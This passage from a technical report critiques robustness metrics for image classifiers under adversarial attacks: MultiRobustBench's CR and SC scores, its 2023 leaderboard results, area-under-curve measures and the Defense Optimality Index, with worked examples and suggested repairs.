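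A larger knowledge set can only add pairs, so the maximum over them can't fall. It also makes pairs with very similar strengths more likely. The next table counts each group's known attacks, including unmodified images, and all the pairs that contain at least one of them, before applying α. The fourth column estimates the smallest strength gap we would expect if reference errors were spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

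| Training attack | Known attacks | Possible pairs | Smallest gap expected by chance | Gap inferred from the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 5 | 890 | 5.6 images | 2.3 images |
| L∞ | 7 | 1,239 | 4.0 images | 2 images |
| L1, L2 and L∞ | 16 | 2,760 | 1.8 images | 1.3 images |
| LPIPS | 21 | 3,570 | 1.4 images | 1 image at most |

The estimate is rough, and real reference errors are probably bunched together, which would make the gaps smaller. But the order is the same in both columns. The LPIPS models' high constants could therefore come largely from having 21 known attacks instead of 5. A defender who gained accuracy by training on more attacks could easily end up with a worse SC.

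### When better accuracy counts as instability

In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues describe SC as how much accuracy fluctuates under a "slightly harder attack". The formula also covers slightly easier attacks. It uses the absolute value of the accuracy gap, so a defence that does much better on an unseen attack gets the same score as one that does much worse.

One LPIPS-trained model in the 2022 paper had 64.5% accuracy against StAdv, which it had not trained on, and only 9.8% against a strong LPIPS attack. If the two attacks had similar strengths, the 54.7-point difference would count as instability under SC, and a model with 9.8% on both would score better. Adding variation regularisation changed the two accuracies to 61.8% and 30.8%, which narrowed the gap by 23.7 points. Most of that came from higher accuracy against LPIPS, but 2.7 points came from lower accuracy against StAdv,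 and both changes would improve the model's SC. The published constants don't show whether the gaps that determined them were losses or gains in accuracy.

Counting only losses in accuracy would fix this. The numerator would become max(0, acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)), where P₁ is inside the knowledge set and P₂ is outside it. Even then, a classifier that labels every picture "cat" would have a perfect SC of 0, so SC should be reported with accuracy or CR.

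### Possible repairs

The simplest way to handle small denominators is to set a minimum strength gap. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar minimum in a metric of the same form. The metric divides the change in an explanation of a model's prediction by the small change in the input that caused it, and keeps the largest ratio. If the denominator is smaller than a fixed value, the metric uses that value instead.

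They chose a very small minimum for the denominator, only to avoid dividing by zero, but SC needs a larger one. A minimum of 0.01 points would not change the constants for L2, L∞ and the union of three, if the inferred gaps are right. A minimum of 0.5 points, about the standard error of a single accuracy measurement, would limit SC to 200. The pair of attacks that seems to determine the L2 constants would then give ratios of 21 to 52 instead of 458 to 1,110, although other pairs might then determine the constants.

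Another option is to replace the maximum with a quantile, such as the ratio that 95% of pairs stay below. A third is to fit a straight line through the pairs, which reduces the effect of noise in any one pair. The next table applies these options to the worked example, before and after the new measurement of StAdv's strength. Because there are only three pairs, it uses the median instead of a higher quantile. The line passes through zero, so its slope is Σ(strength gap × accuracy gap) / Σ(strength gap)².

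| Measure | StAdv strength 30.5 | StAdv strength 30.05 |
|---|---|---|
| SC | 120 | 1,200 |
| SC, treating smaller strength gaps as 0.5 | 120 | 120 |
| SC, leaving out strength gaps under 0.5 | 120 | 3 |
| Median ratio | 3 | 3 |
| Slope of the fitted line | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Largest accuracy gap | 60 points | 60 points |

Leaving out close pairs is risky because it removes the model's collapse against StAdv from the score. The median misses it in both cases. A higher quantile would be safer, but how high depends on the benchmark. An L2-trained defence has 890 possible pairs. If strengths were evenly spread, roughly 50 of those pairs would be within 3 points, and about six of the 50 would involve StAdv. A 95% quantile ignores the top two or three ratios and would probably still show a general weakness to StAdv. An 80% quantile ignores the top ten and could hide that weakness completely.

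The fitted line has the opposite fault to SC because it gives the least weight to the closest pairs. Its slope therefore falls when StAdv's measured strength moves closer to L2's, even though the model fails just as badly. The line works better within one attack type, where accuracy changes gradually with strength. Scionis and colleagues score the whole robustness curve, so they don't need to choose pairs.

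The largest accuracy gap across attack types is probably the most useful replacement for SC. It keeps α but drops the denominator, so it measures how many points the defence can lose when an attacker switches from a known attack to an unseen one of similar difficulty. Noise in the reference can still move an attack across the 3-point limit, but it can no longer multiply the score by ten. The gap is likely to be more sensitive to α than most of the published constants are, because a pair 3 points apart counts as much as a very close one, so it would make sense to report it for several values of α.

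## What the two metrics showed when applied to real defences

In 2023 Dai and colleagues scored 16 published defences on both metrics, testing each one on CIFAR-10 against 180 attacks. It was the largest test of its kind at the time. The defences did fairly well on average, with a best CR-ind-avg of 67.76, but very badly in the worst case, with a best CR-ind-worst of 3.30. These scores cover only defences from 2022 or earlier.

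### The 2023 leaderboards

The table shows the six defences with the highest average scores. "Known tests" counts how many of the 181 tests, including the one on unmodified images, matched something the defence had trained on. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reprints the last two averages from the leaderboard. The range for variation regularisation follows from its rank.

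| Defence | Known tests | Clean accuracy | CR-ind-avg | CR-ind-worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned noise, three norms, extra data | 16 | 88.87% | 67.76 | 2.47 at most |
| TRADES, L2, synthetic images | 5 | 91.79% | 65.44 | 2.47 at most |
| Learned noise, three norms | 16 | 81.45% | 63.54 | 2.47 at most |
| Variation regularisation, LPIPS | 21 | 72.47% | 58.5 to 63.5 | 3.30 |
| Manifold regularisation | 1 | 72.14% | 58.74 | 2.47 |
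| Perceptual adversarial training, LPIPS | 21 | 71.58% | 58.49 | 3.04 |

Having more known attacks among the tests did not guarantee a defence a better average. The TRADES model, trained only on L2 attacks, came within 2.3 points of the leader, which was trained on three norms. The two LPIPS models had the most known attacks among the tests but ranked lower. Extra training data seems to have mattered more. The first and third defences use the same method and network design, and the extra data raised CR-ind-avg by 4.2 points and clean accuracy by 7.4 points.

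The defences ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average score took the top three places by worst-case score. They also had the lowest clean accuracy of all 16 defences, and Dai and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off between clean accuracy and worst-case robustness. The evidence is thin because the worst-case scores are so close to zero. If the reference accuracy on the decisive attack were 50% for all three, they would classify about 165, 152 and 124 of the 10,000 test images correctly. The standard error of such a count is about 12 images, so the gap between first and second place could easily be due to chance.

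The defences fell furthest short of the specialists on attacks that move pixels. The best single-CR was 38.48 on Elastic attacks, from an L∞-trained model in seventh place, and 50.35 on StAdv, from the perceptual model in sixth. None of the 16 defences had trained on either attack. Dai and colleagues call these attacks the most challenging to defend against, but CR already divides by what direct training achieves, so a low ratio means that robustness to other attacks carries over poorly to these two.

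Each attack type supplies 20 of the 181 tests, so a defence that raised its single-CR on Elastic attacks from 38 to 80 would add about 4.6 points to its CR-ind-avg, more than the gap between first and third place.

### Changing one thing at a time

The 16 defences differ in their networks, data and training attacks all at once. To separate these influences, Dai and colleagues trained models of their own with four choices of training attack: LPIPS with ε = 0.5, L∞ with 8/255, L2 with 0.5, and a random choice among L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. For each choice they ran three experiments:

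- To study network size, they compared ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, where the number is the count of layers.
- To study the length of training, they saved copies of a ResNet-18 as training went on. Under LPIPS, L∞ and L2 training, they ran it for 200 epochs and saved it every five.
- To study data, they trained a ResNet-18 with and without a million synthetic images.

They repeated the training three times in each setting. The main results were:

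| Training attack | Smaller networks | Longer training | A million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Higher CR, lower SC | Average up, worst case down, SC up | Average up, worst case and SC about the same |
| L∞ | Higher CR, lower SC | Average up, worst case down early and then flat, SC up | Average up, worst case about the same, SC down |
| L2 | Higher CR, lower SC | Average up, worst case down early and then flat, SC up | Average up, worst case down, SC down |
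| L1, L2 and L∞ | Higher CR, no clear trend in SC | Average up, worst case down, SC up | Average and worst case up, SC about the same |

The result on network size was unexpected, because larger networks usually resist a single known attack better. Under L∞ training, for example, ResNet-101 had much higher clean accuracy than the small networks but a lower CR. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attacks they train on and so do worse against others. The pattern has exceptions. Under LPIPS training, larger networks tended to have better worst-case ratios on StAdv and ReColor attacks. With the three norms combined, ResNet-34 had the best average result and ResNet-18 had the best worst-case result.

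The experiment also can't show that size alone caused the drop, because ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are built from a different kind of block than the two smaller networks. The three best average scores on the leaderboard all came from defences that used WRN-28-10, a much wider network than ResNet-18. Those defences differ from the controlled runs in other ways too, but their scores make it hard to recommend small networks in general.

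Longer LPIPS training lowered the worst case because the lowest ratio on Elastic attacks fell as training went on. For most other attack types, the lowest ratio peaked at or near the end of training. On LPIPS attacks, it began to fall after about 100 epochs, a sign that the network was overfitting its training images. Dai and colleagues then added Elastic attacks with ε = 0.7 to the training, but the curves hardly changed. One possible reason is that the lowest ratio came from attacks stronger than any in training, since the benchmark tests Elastic attacks up to ε = 1.

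Elastic attacks also determined the worst-case result for synthetic data. Adding synthetic images to LPIPS training raised the lowest ratio on six of the nine attack types (L1, L2, L∞, LPIPS and both kinds of JPEG) and lowered it substantially on StAdv and ReColor. The ratio did not improve on Elastic. Because the overall CR-ind-worst is the minimum over all nine types, it barely changed and did not reflect the changes on the other eight.

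The average score in that experiment was 69.14, which is 1.38 points above the best on the leaderboard. Dai and colleagues call it a new best but warn that it is not directly comparable with the leaderboard, because they used weaker searches for the L1, L2 and L∞ attacks to save computing time. Those attacks make up 60 of the 181 tests, so the weaker searches would account for the whole lead if they raised the ratios on those tests by an average of 0.042. Where the reference accuracy is 50%, that is an error of only about 2 points of accuracy. In Mądry and colleagues' 2017 experiment, using 20 search steps instead of 7 lowered a model's accuracy by 4 points. The comparison between runs with and without synthetic images is safer, since both were tested with the same attacks.

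### Worse than guessing

The study's main finding was that every defence did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. For a simple comparison, a program that labels every picture "cat" has 10% accuracy on all 181 tests.

A program that ignores the picture gets its lowest ratio on unmodified images, where the reference accuracy is highest. An ordinary ResNet-18 classifies about 95% of these correctly, so the program's CR-ind-worst is 100 × 10 / 95, or about 10.5. That is three times the best score on the leaderboard. Its SC is 0, while the lowest among the 16 defences was 1.75. The program would therefore have beaten every entry on both measures.

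The headline is correct, but the comparison with guessing makes the defences sound worse than they are. An attacker can exploit any classifier that uses the picture, and a strong enough attack can reduce its accuracy to zero. The benchmark's strongest L2 attacks are five times the usual limit, and its strongest L∞ attacks are about three times. A CR-ind-worst of 3.30 could mean a serious, fixable weakness, such as 2% accuracy where a specialist reaches 60%, or a much less important one, such as 0.3% where even the specialist reaches only 10%.

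Later results show that the problem also occurs with weaker attacks. In 2025 Dai and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models against 12 attack types at moderate strengths. An L∞-trained model had 6.34% accuracy against StAdv attacks with ε = 0.05, the middle of MultiRobustBench's range. Training with the random-noise penalty raised this to 42.25%, and the improved model did better than guessing on all 12 types, with a lowest accuracy of 26.57%. But its union accuracy, where the attacker can choose among the 12 for each picture, was only 8.36%, lower than the "cat" program's accuracy. The penalty also lowered clean accuracy from 85.53% to 78.04%.

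Making a good classifier worse can easily improve its worst-case score. Suppose the defence with the best average score answered "cat" at random 32% of the time and worked normally otherwise. Its accuracy would be at least 3.2% under any attack, so its CR-ind-worst would be at least 3.37, enough for first place. Its clean accuracy would fall from 88.87% to about 64%. MultiRobustBench's rules exclude this trick because they require a model to always give the same output for the same input. But the example shows that a CR of 3 or 4 is weak evidence that a defence is useful.

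The same effect changes how to read the experiments on training time. An untrained network is close to guessing, so its accuracy is about 10% under every attack and its CR-ind-worst is near 10. As it learns, accuracy rises on clean pictures and weak attacks but falls towards zero on the hardest ones. Dai and colleagues give this explanation for the early fall in CR-ind-worst under L∞ training.

It probably also explains part of the rise in SC. Accuracy on two attacks can differ by 50 points only if the network has learned to resist at least one of them. A higher SC later in training may therefore reflect new robustness to some attacks, lost robustness to others, or both. Using CR-ind-worst or SC alone to decide when to stop training might select a network that has learned almost nothing.

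The "cat" program's clean accuracy of 10% shows that it is useless. Its CR-ind-avg also shows this, though less clearly. It would be about 26 if the reference accuracies were spread evenly between 10% and 95%. Manifold regularisation has an SC almost as low as the program's, but its clean accuracy of 72.14% and CR-ind-avg of 58.74 show that it has learned to classify images and resist many attacks.

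### Use since 2023

Later researchers seem to have used CR only occasionally and SC hardly at all. Even Sihui Dai, the benchmark's lead author, used neither in the 2025 paper on continual training, which reports plain accuracies.

For the attacks in that paper, dividing by a reference would have changed little. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on L2 attacks and then fine-tuned it three times, as StAdv, L∞ and ReColor attacks became known. They compared several ways to choose the attacks for fine-tuning, including using only the newest attack, using whichever known attack was most damaging for each picture, and sampling from the known attacks while favouring those with the highest loss. Some versions also penalised large changes in the network's outputs under attack.

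The last two columns below are a new calculation from the paper's results. The reference for each attack is the best accuracy that any CIFAR-10 model reached against it in the paper's main comparisons: 70.53% for L2, 65.14% for StAdv, 51.53% for L∞ and 72.35% for ReColor.

| Fine-tuning method | Average accuracy | Union accuracy | Average ratio × 100 | Lowest ratio × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled attacks, with penalty | 58.9% | 34.9% | 89.3 | 70.6 |
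| Most damaging attack | 57.7% | 36.0% | 87.8 | 73.3 |
| Sampled attacks | 54.4% | 29.4% | 82.6 | 68.8 |
| Newest attack, with penalty | 46.0% | 19.2% | 69.0 | 39.6 |
| Newest attack | 42.3% | 2.5% | 63.3 | 6.0 |

The average ratio ranks the methods in the same order as average accuracy, and the lowest ratio ranks them in the same order as union accuracy. The four references are fairly close together, so dividing by them changes the weight of each attack only modestly. MultiRobustBench covers attacks from almost harmless to nearly unbeatable, so the division matters much more there. For a small set of attacks of similar difficulty, training a specialist for each one may not be worth the effort.

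The bottom row also shows that an average ratio can hide poor performance on one attack. That model's average ratio was 63.3, even though its accuracy on StAdv attacks was 3.93% because it had lost most of its robustness to them while training on newer attacks.

Wang and colleagues do report CR, in an appendix. Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), fine-tunes a model against many attack types but uses only one at each training step, to save time. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to play. Each attack type v gets a score:

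score(v) = exp(α × R(v)) + √(2 log N / N(v))

R(v) is a reward that is higher when training on attack v has recently reduced the model's loss on that attack and the others. N(v) is the number of times the method has chosen v, and N is the total over all attacks. The second term gives rarely chosen attacks a bonus, so the method keeps checking whether they have become useful. The method then picks an attack at random, with probabilities proportional to the scores and to weights the user sets.

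Wang and colleagues tested whether CAS works on different networks by comparing it with a leaderboard entry for each of four designs. Computation is measured in petaFLOPs, each of which is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations.

| Network | Leaderboard defence | CR-ind-avg: defence, CAS | Computing cost: defence, CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Manifold regularisation | 58.74, 61.87 | 39.0, 28.3 |
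| PreActResNet-18 | E-AT | 52.17, 51.89 | 6.0, 6.2 |
| WRN-28-10 | Learned noise, no extra data | 63.54, 61.05 | 621.0, 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Perceptual adversarial training | 58.49, 57.17 | 457.0, 94.8 |

CAS had the higher average ratio on only one of the four designs. Its main advantage was that it needed less computation. On WRN-28-10 it used about a twelfth as much and scored 2.5 points lower, a trade that many developers would accept. Wang and colleagues describe its robustness as competitive or superior, which is fair for the ResNet-18 but generous for the WRN-28-10. The leaderboard also has stronger entries for two of these designs. The overall leader uses WRN-28-10 with extra data, and the LPIPS model with variation regularisation uses ResNet-50 and ranks above perceptual adversarial training on average.

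The defences also trained on different attacks. In its main experiments, CAS trains on 21 attack types, including L1, L2, L∞, Elastic, JPEG and one of the two searches that the leaderboard uses for LPIPS. If the runs in the table used the same 21, CAS had trained on most of the leaderboard's attack types, while manifold regularisation had trained on none. CR does not adjust for this, so CAS's 3-point lead over manifold regularisation is less impressive than it looks.

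Wang and colleagues do not report CR-ind-worst or SC for CAS. Their main results use weighted average accuracy. By that measure, CAS reached 51.79% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 52.07% of a method that took about 20 times as long. These averages can't show whether training on 21 attack types removed the near-total failures that Dai and colleagues found in 2023.

The leaderboard has changed little. In December 2025 MultiRobustBench still covered only CIFAR-10 and the original 180 attacks. Dai and colleagues had hoped to add other image datasets but warned that testing large networks or ImageNet would take a lot of computation. At least one defence, the E-AT model in Wang and colleagues' comparison, has been added to the original 16. In April 2026 *Auto-ART* still cited the 2023 result that worst-case robustness was below random guessing, and listed worst-case behaviour as an open problem.

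## Whole robustness curves and the Defense Optimality Index

RobustBench and many papers rank defences at one standard ε, but if two defences' robustness curves cross, their ranking reverses at the crossing. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI), which Scionis and colleagues introduced in July 2026, uses the whole curve. It divides the area under a defence's curve by the area under the curve of an imaginary model that resists attacks on each image as well as the best defence in a pool does for that image.

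### Curves that cross

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives a clear example of crossing robustness curves for small CIFAR-10 networks under L∞ attacks. The table converts its error rates into robust accuracies.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a provable robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
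| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for L1 and L∞ | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four methods at ε = 1/255, the third best at 4/255 and the worst at 8/255. Papers on CIFAR-10 commonly tested values in this range, so a researcher could have made adversarial training look like the best or the worst method just by choosing ε.

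The same paper proves that two curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite lists of strengths with no value in common, one can construct a set of data and two classifiers so that the first classifier is more robust at every strength on one list and the second at every strength on the other. The proof places the data on a line and gives the classifiers different cut-off points. Some of the data lie near the first cut-off and the rest near the second, at distances chosen so that the classifiers alternately lose accuracy as ε grows. The proof shows that results at a few strengths do not guarantee which classifier is more robust at the strengths in between, although real curves are unlikely to alternate like this.

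Training at a single ε makes robustness curves more likely to cross just beyond that value. Like Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, two of the networks in the paper lost accuracy faster once attacks passed roughly the strength used in training, possibly because training had moved their decision boundaries just far enough to withstand attacks of that strength. Plotting the whole curve shows this faster decline.

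### From a curve to an area

The area under a curve condenses it into one number. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the Area Under the Accuracy Curve (AUAC), which is the average accuracy over all strengths up to a chosen cut-off:

AUAC = (1/ε_max) × ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_max

Their own defence showed why testing at a single attack strength was not enough. It adds a penalty to adversarial training for differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, with a setting σ that controls how those differences are measured. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the version with σ = 100 scored 47.09% at attack strength ε = 2/255, compared with 42.46% for the version with σ = 1. At ε = 8/255, the version with σ = 1 was ahead, with 28.77% compared with 24.02%.

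The area has a simple meaning. Without a cut-off, it equals the average size of the smallest change that fools the model:

1. Let dᵢ be the size of the smallest change that fools the model on image i. If the model gets the unmodified image wrong, dᵢ is 0.
2. Image i counts as correct at every strength below dᵢ and at no strength above it. With n images, it therefore adds a strip of height 1/n and length dᵢ to the area.
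3. Adding up the strips gives an area of (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n, which is the mean of the distances.

Suppose model A has distances of 1, 3 and 5 on three images. Its accuracy is 100% up to a strength of 1, 67% from 1 to 3, and 33% from 3 to 5. The area under the curve is 1 + 2 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 3, which is also the mean of the three distances. If the curve is cut off at ε_max, any larger distance counts as ε_max.

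Researchers used this mean before they drew the curves. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines robustness as the average size of the smallest change that flips a classifier's answer. This differs slightly from the area, because an image that the classifier already gets wrong still has a positive distance. In *MACER*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) use a version of the mean for certified defences, which come with a proof that no change within a certain radius of an image can alter the answer. They note that the area under the curve of certified accuracy equals the average certified radius (ACR). They adopted ACR because two models are hard to compare when neither is better at every radius, as with their own model and its main rival.

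### What an area hides

Two models can have the same area even though one declines steadily and the other collapses. Suppose the distances on five images are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for one model, and 3 on every image for another, so both areas are 3. The first model loses 20 points of accuracy at each whole number from 1 to 5. The second has 100% accuracy against attacks of strength 2.9 but zero at 3.1, where the first still has 40%. The second model is the better choice for someone who is sure that attackers can't exceed 2.9, and the first is probably better for someone who is unsure.

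Whether a model collapses can also depend on the norm used to measure the attack's size. Göpfert constructed a classifier with a curved decision boundary and placed every data point exactly one unit from it in L2 distance. Accuracy under L2 attacks falls from 100% to zero at a single attack strength, but under L1 and L∞ attacks it falls in several steps. This can't happen with a linear classifier, whose curves for the three norms are stretched copies of each other.

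The choice of cut-off can decide which model has the larger area. Bouniot and colleagues used two cut-offs for L∞ attacks. They chose 16/255 because larger changes become visible, and 30/255 because people can no longer recognise the picture beyond that. On CIFAR-10, the best setting of their defence depended on which one they used:

| Setting | AUAC up to 16/255 | AUAC up to 30/255 | Average accuracy between 16/255 and 30/255 |
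|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 44.26% | 29.69% | 13.0% |
| σ = 10 | 44.69% | 28.09% | 9.1% |
| σ = 100 | 44.38% | 27.11% | 7.4% |

The last column, which follows from the other two, shows that σ = 1 wins at the wider cut-off entirely because of its accuracy against visible changes. That accuracy matters for a system that must read damaged or vandalised pictures, but much less for one whose operators would notice the changes.

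The data also limit how large a sensible cut-off can be. In the 2020 comparison, the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images from different classes was 0.27 apart in L∞ distance. The image halfway between them is within 0.135, or about 34/255, of both. Since a classifier can give that image only one label, it can't resist attacks of that strength on both originals. Bouniot and colleagues' wider cut-off is just below this value. For a set of German traffic signs, the closest pair was 0.07 apart, so the same conflict starts at about 9/255.

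### Why a mean distance favours easy images

An average distance can rise because a model becomes even more robust on images that were already hard to attack. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, found that this had distorted a whole line of research. Randomized smoothing is a certified defence that labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. The certified radius is

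R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the amount of noise, p is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The radius is zero unless p is above one half, and it rises steeply as p approaches 1. Increasing p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about as much to ACR as increasing it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one.

To test how much this matters, Sun and colleagues focused training on easy images. They discarded hard images partway through training, showed the network the easiest ones more often, and searched for noise that could still fool it on those. This method had the highest ACR of any they compared on CIFAR-10. At one noise level, ACR rose from 0.562 with ordinary noise training to 0.760. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 rose from 9.4% to 29.0%, but accuracy at a radius of zero fell from 68.7% to 59.3%.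 They also surveyed papers from leading conferences. Of ten that claimed a new best result with a customised model, seven based the claim on ACR without being better at every radius.

The steep formula is specific to randomized smoothing, so the distortion should be milder for distances from attacks. The basic problem remains, because raising model A's largest distance from 5 to 8 in the three-image example adds as much area as raising its smallest from 1 to 4. The second improvement is worth more if changes larger than 5 are obvious to anyone.

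In the extreme case, a program that labels every picture "cat" has an infinite area under its curve, because no change to a photograph of a cat can fool it. Sun and colleagues proved that such a program's ACR can also exceed any value if it labels enough noisy copies. A cut-off removes the problem, since the program's AUAC on CIFAR-10 is then 10%, whatever the cut-off. The ARA metric also removes it by subtracting the accuracy of random guessing before measuring the area, which gives the program a score of zero. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) objects that even ARA uses the entire curve above guessing, regardless of what the model is for. It instead sets a minimum acceptable accuracy, which determines the range of attack strengths over which the model is still useful.

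### The defence frontier

An area on its own doesn't show how much improvement is possible. DOI adds a reference, in three steps.

The first is to find the distances. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest damaging change to an image, rather than any damaging change within a fixed ε, so one distance per image is enough to draw the whole curve. Scionis and colleagues run several such attacks and keep the smallest change found for each image.

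Next comes the area, which they call AUREC (Area Under the Robustness Evaluation Curve):

AUREC(f) = ∫ ρ(ε; f) dε

Here ρ(ε; f) is the robust accuracy of model f at strength ε. *AttackBench* (2024) had used an area of this kind to compare attacks. A smaller area is better for an attack, because a stronger attack lowers the curve, while a larger area is better for a defence.

The last step is the defence frontier. For each image x, it takes the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves, and DOI divides a model's area by the area that results:

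d*(x) = max over models f of d(x; f)

DOI(f) = AUREC(f) / AUREC(frontier)

All the areas extend to the strength at which the frontier's accuracy reaches zero, so there is no cut-off to choose. In the three-image example, suppose the pool contains model A and a model B with distances of 4, 2 and 2:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Mean distance (area) | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.75 |
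| B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Frontier | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The frontier is higher than the better of the two curves, as the accuracies at each strength show:

| | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 33% | 3 |
| B | 100% | 100% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 2.67 |
| Better of A and B | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 33% | 3.33 |
| Frontier | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 4 |

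Between strengths 2 and 3, A fails on image 1 and B fails on images 2 and 3. The frontier fails on none of them, because it uses B's result on image 1 and A's results on the other two. Scionis and colleagues describe the frontier in their abstract as "the maximum robustness across the model set at each perturbation size", which would be the third row, but their formula gives the fourth. Against the third row, A would score 0.90 and B 0.80.

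It may therefore be impossible for any single model to reach a DOI of 1. Suppose one model has distances of 2 and 4 on two images, and another has 4 and 2. Their curves are identical, but the frontier has a distance of 4 on both images, so each model scores 0.75. They fall short only because they are strong on different images, which doesn't prove that one model could be strong on both. A future model could also beat the frontier.

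Taking a maximum also makes the frontier sensitive to failed attacks. If the attacks miss a small damaging change to one image for one model, the measured distance will be too large. That distance may then enter the frontier and lower the DOI of every other model.

DOI gives equal weight to every attack strength up to the end of the frontier, so it still involves a judgement about which strengths matter, even though it doesn't require a standard ε. If A and B faced attacks only up to strength 2, the areas would be 1.67 for A, 2 for B and 2 for the frontier. B would then have a perfect score and A would have 0.83, the reverse of their order over the full range. Scionis and colleagues make a similar point about AUREC, and advise choosing between two defences according to where on the curve robustness matters most for the intended use.

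### Thirty defences under four norms

Scionis and colleagues tested 20 defences on CIFAR-10 (C1 to C20) and ten on ImageNet (I1 to I10), using 1,000 images for each. They used the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, and L0, which counts how many values an attack changes.

They first ranked the defences by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten strengths. Under L2 attacks, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places as ε varied. Under L∞ attacks, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two. Counting places exaggerates some of these changes, because a difference of a few images can separate several defences. At the standard ε for ImageNet under L∞, for instance, I3 comes first with 54.1% and I9 is one image behind with 54.0%.

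Some of the changes are substantial, however. At the standard L2 strength of 0.5, C19 has 70.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and C9 has 58.9%. Their curves cross at a higher strength, and over the whole range C9 has a DOI of 60.4% against 59.5% for C19. That difference is too small to separate the two on 1,000 images, whereas C19 leads by 11 points at the standard strength. On ImageNet, I3 drops from first to fourth under L∞, with a DOI of 75.0% against 83.9% for I9. On CIFAR-10, C6 is third at the standard L∞ strength, 12 images behind the leader, but has the highest DOI by almost 4 points.

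The rankings for different norms have little in common. The table shows the DOIs of six CIFAR-10 defences. The last two columns were calculated for this report from the published values.

| Defence | Trained on | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | L∞ | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 | 50.9 | 25.5 |
| C8 | L1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 | 65.6 | 43.3 |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 | 57.7 | 45.6 |
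| C10 | L∞ | 23.5 | 24.2 | 56.4 | 70.7 | 43.7 | 23.5 |
| C11 | L2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 62.7 | 50.1 |
| C16 | L0 | 72.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 | 30.7 | 13.5 |

C6 ranks first under L∞ with 87.7 but scores only 25.5 under L1. Its accuracy at the standard L1 strength is 7.8%, compared with 51.7% for C8. Someone who chose by the L∞ ranking alone would get a model that fails against most attacks that concentrate their changes on a few pixel values.

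C10 and C11 allow a fairer comparison of training attacks because both are ResNet-18 networks from the same research project. C11, trained on L2 attacks, scores 26 to 40 points higher than C10 under three of the norms and 16 points lower under L∞. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that L2 training carries over to other attacks better than L∞ training does. Of all 20 defences, C8 has the highest mean and C11 has the highest minimum, although each was trained on only one norm. C9, which was trained on three, leads on neither measure. These defences differ in their networks and training data, so the comparison doesn't show that training on several norms is useless.

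Across the four norms and two datasets, the best DOI in each of the eight rankings is between 72.2 and 87.7, well short of a perfect 100. C6 leads its ranking with a DOI of only 87.7, although its accuracy at the standard L∞ strength is 98% of the highest in the pool. Much of the 12.3-point shortfall probably comes from images on which some other defence happens to be stronger, as in the example of the two models with identical curves.

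### How DOI compares with CR and SC

| | DOI | CR | SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Area under the defence's curve | Accuracy on each attack | Change in accuracy between two attacks |
| What it divides by | Area under the frontier of a pool | Accuracy of a model trained on that attack | Difference in strength between the two attacks |
| Does it combine attack types? | No, each norm has its own score | Yes | Yes, a pair can contain two types |
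| Does it show a steep drop? | No | No | It is meant to, but very small strength differences can dominate it |

DOI is closest to UAR and CR-exp. When the test covers one attack type, all three are ratios of areas, because a sum of accuracies at evenly spaced strengths approximates an area. UAR's six strengths roughly double each time, which gives weak attacks much more influence than in DOI. DOI's reference is also stricter, because it uses the best model for each image, while UAR and CR-exp use the best single model at each strength.

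DOI differs more from Dai and colleagues' CR-ind-avg. If the frontier in the three-image example supplied the reference accuracies, with one test in each of the five intervals, A's CR-ind-avg would be 76.7 and B's 56.7. Their DOIs, 75 and 67, are much closer. Like CR-exp, DOI gives hard attacks less weight, so B loses only a twelfth of the possible DOI for its zero accuracy in the last interval, compared with a fifth of the possible CR-ind-avg.

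CR has the advantage of covering many kinds of attack in one score. A user could combine DOIs in the same way, as the mean and minimum in the table above do. But the published values cover only the four norms, not attacks that warp the picture or shift its colours.

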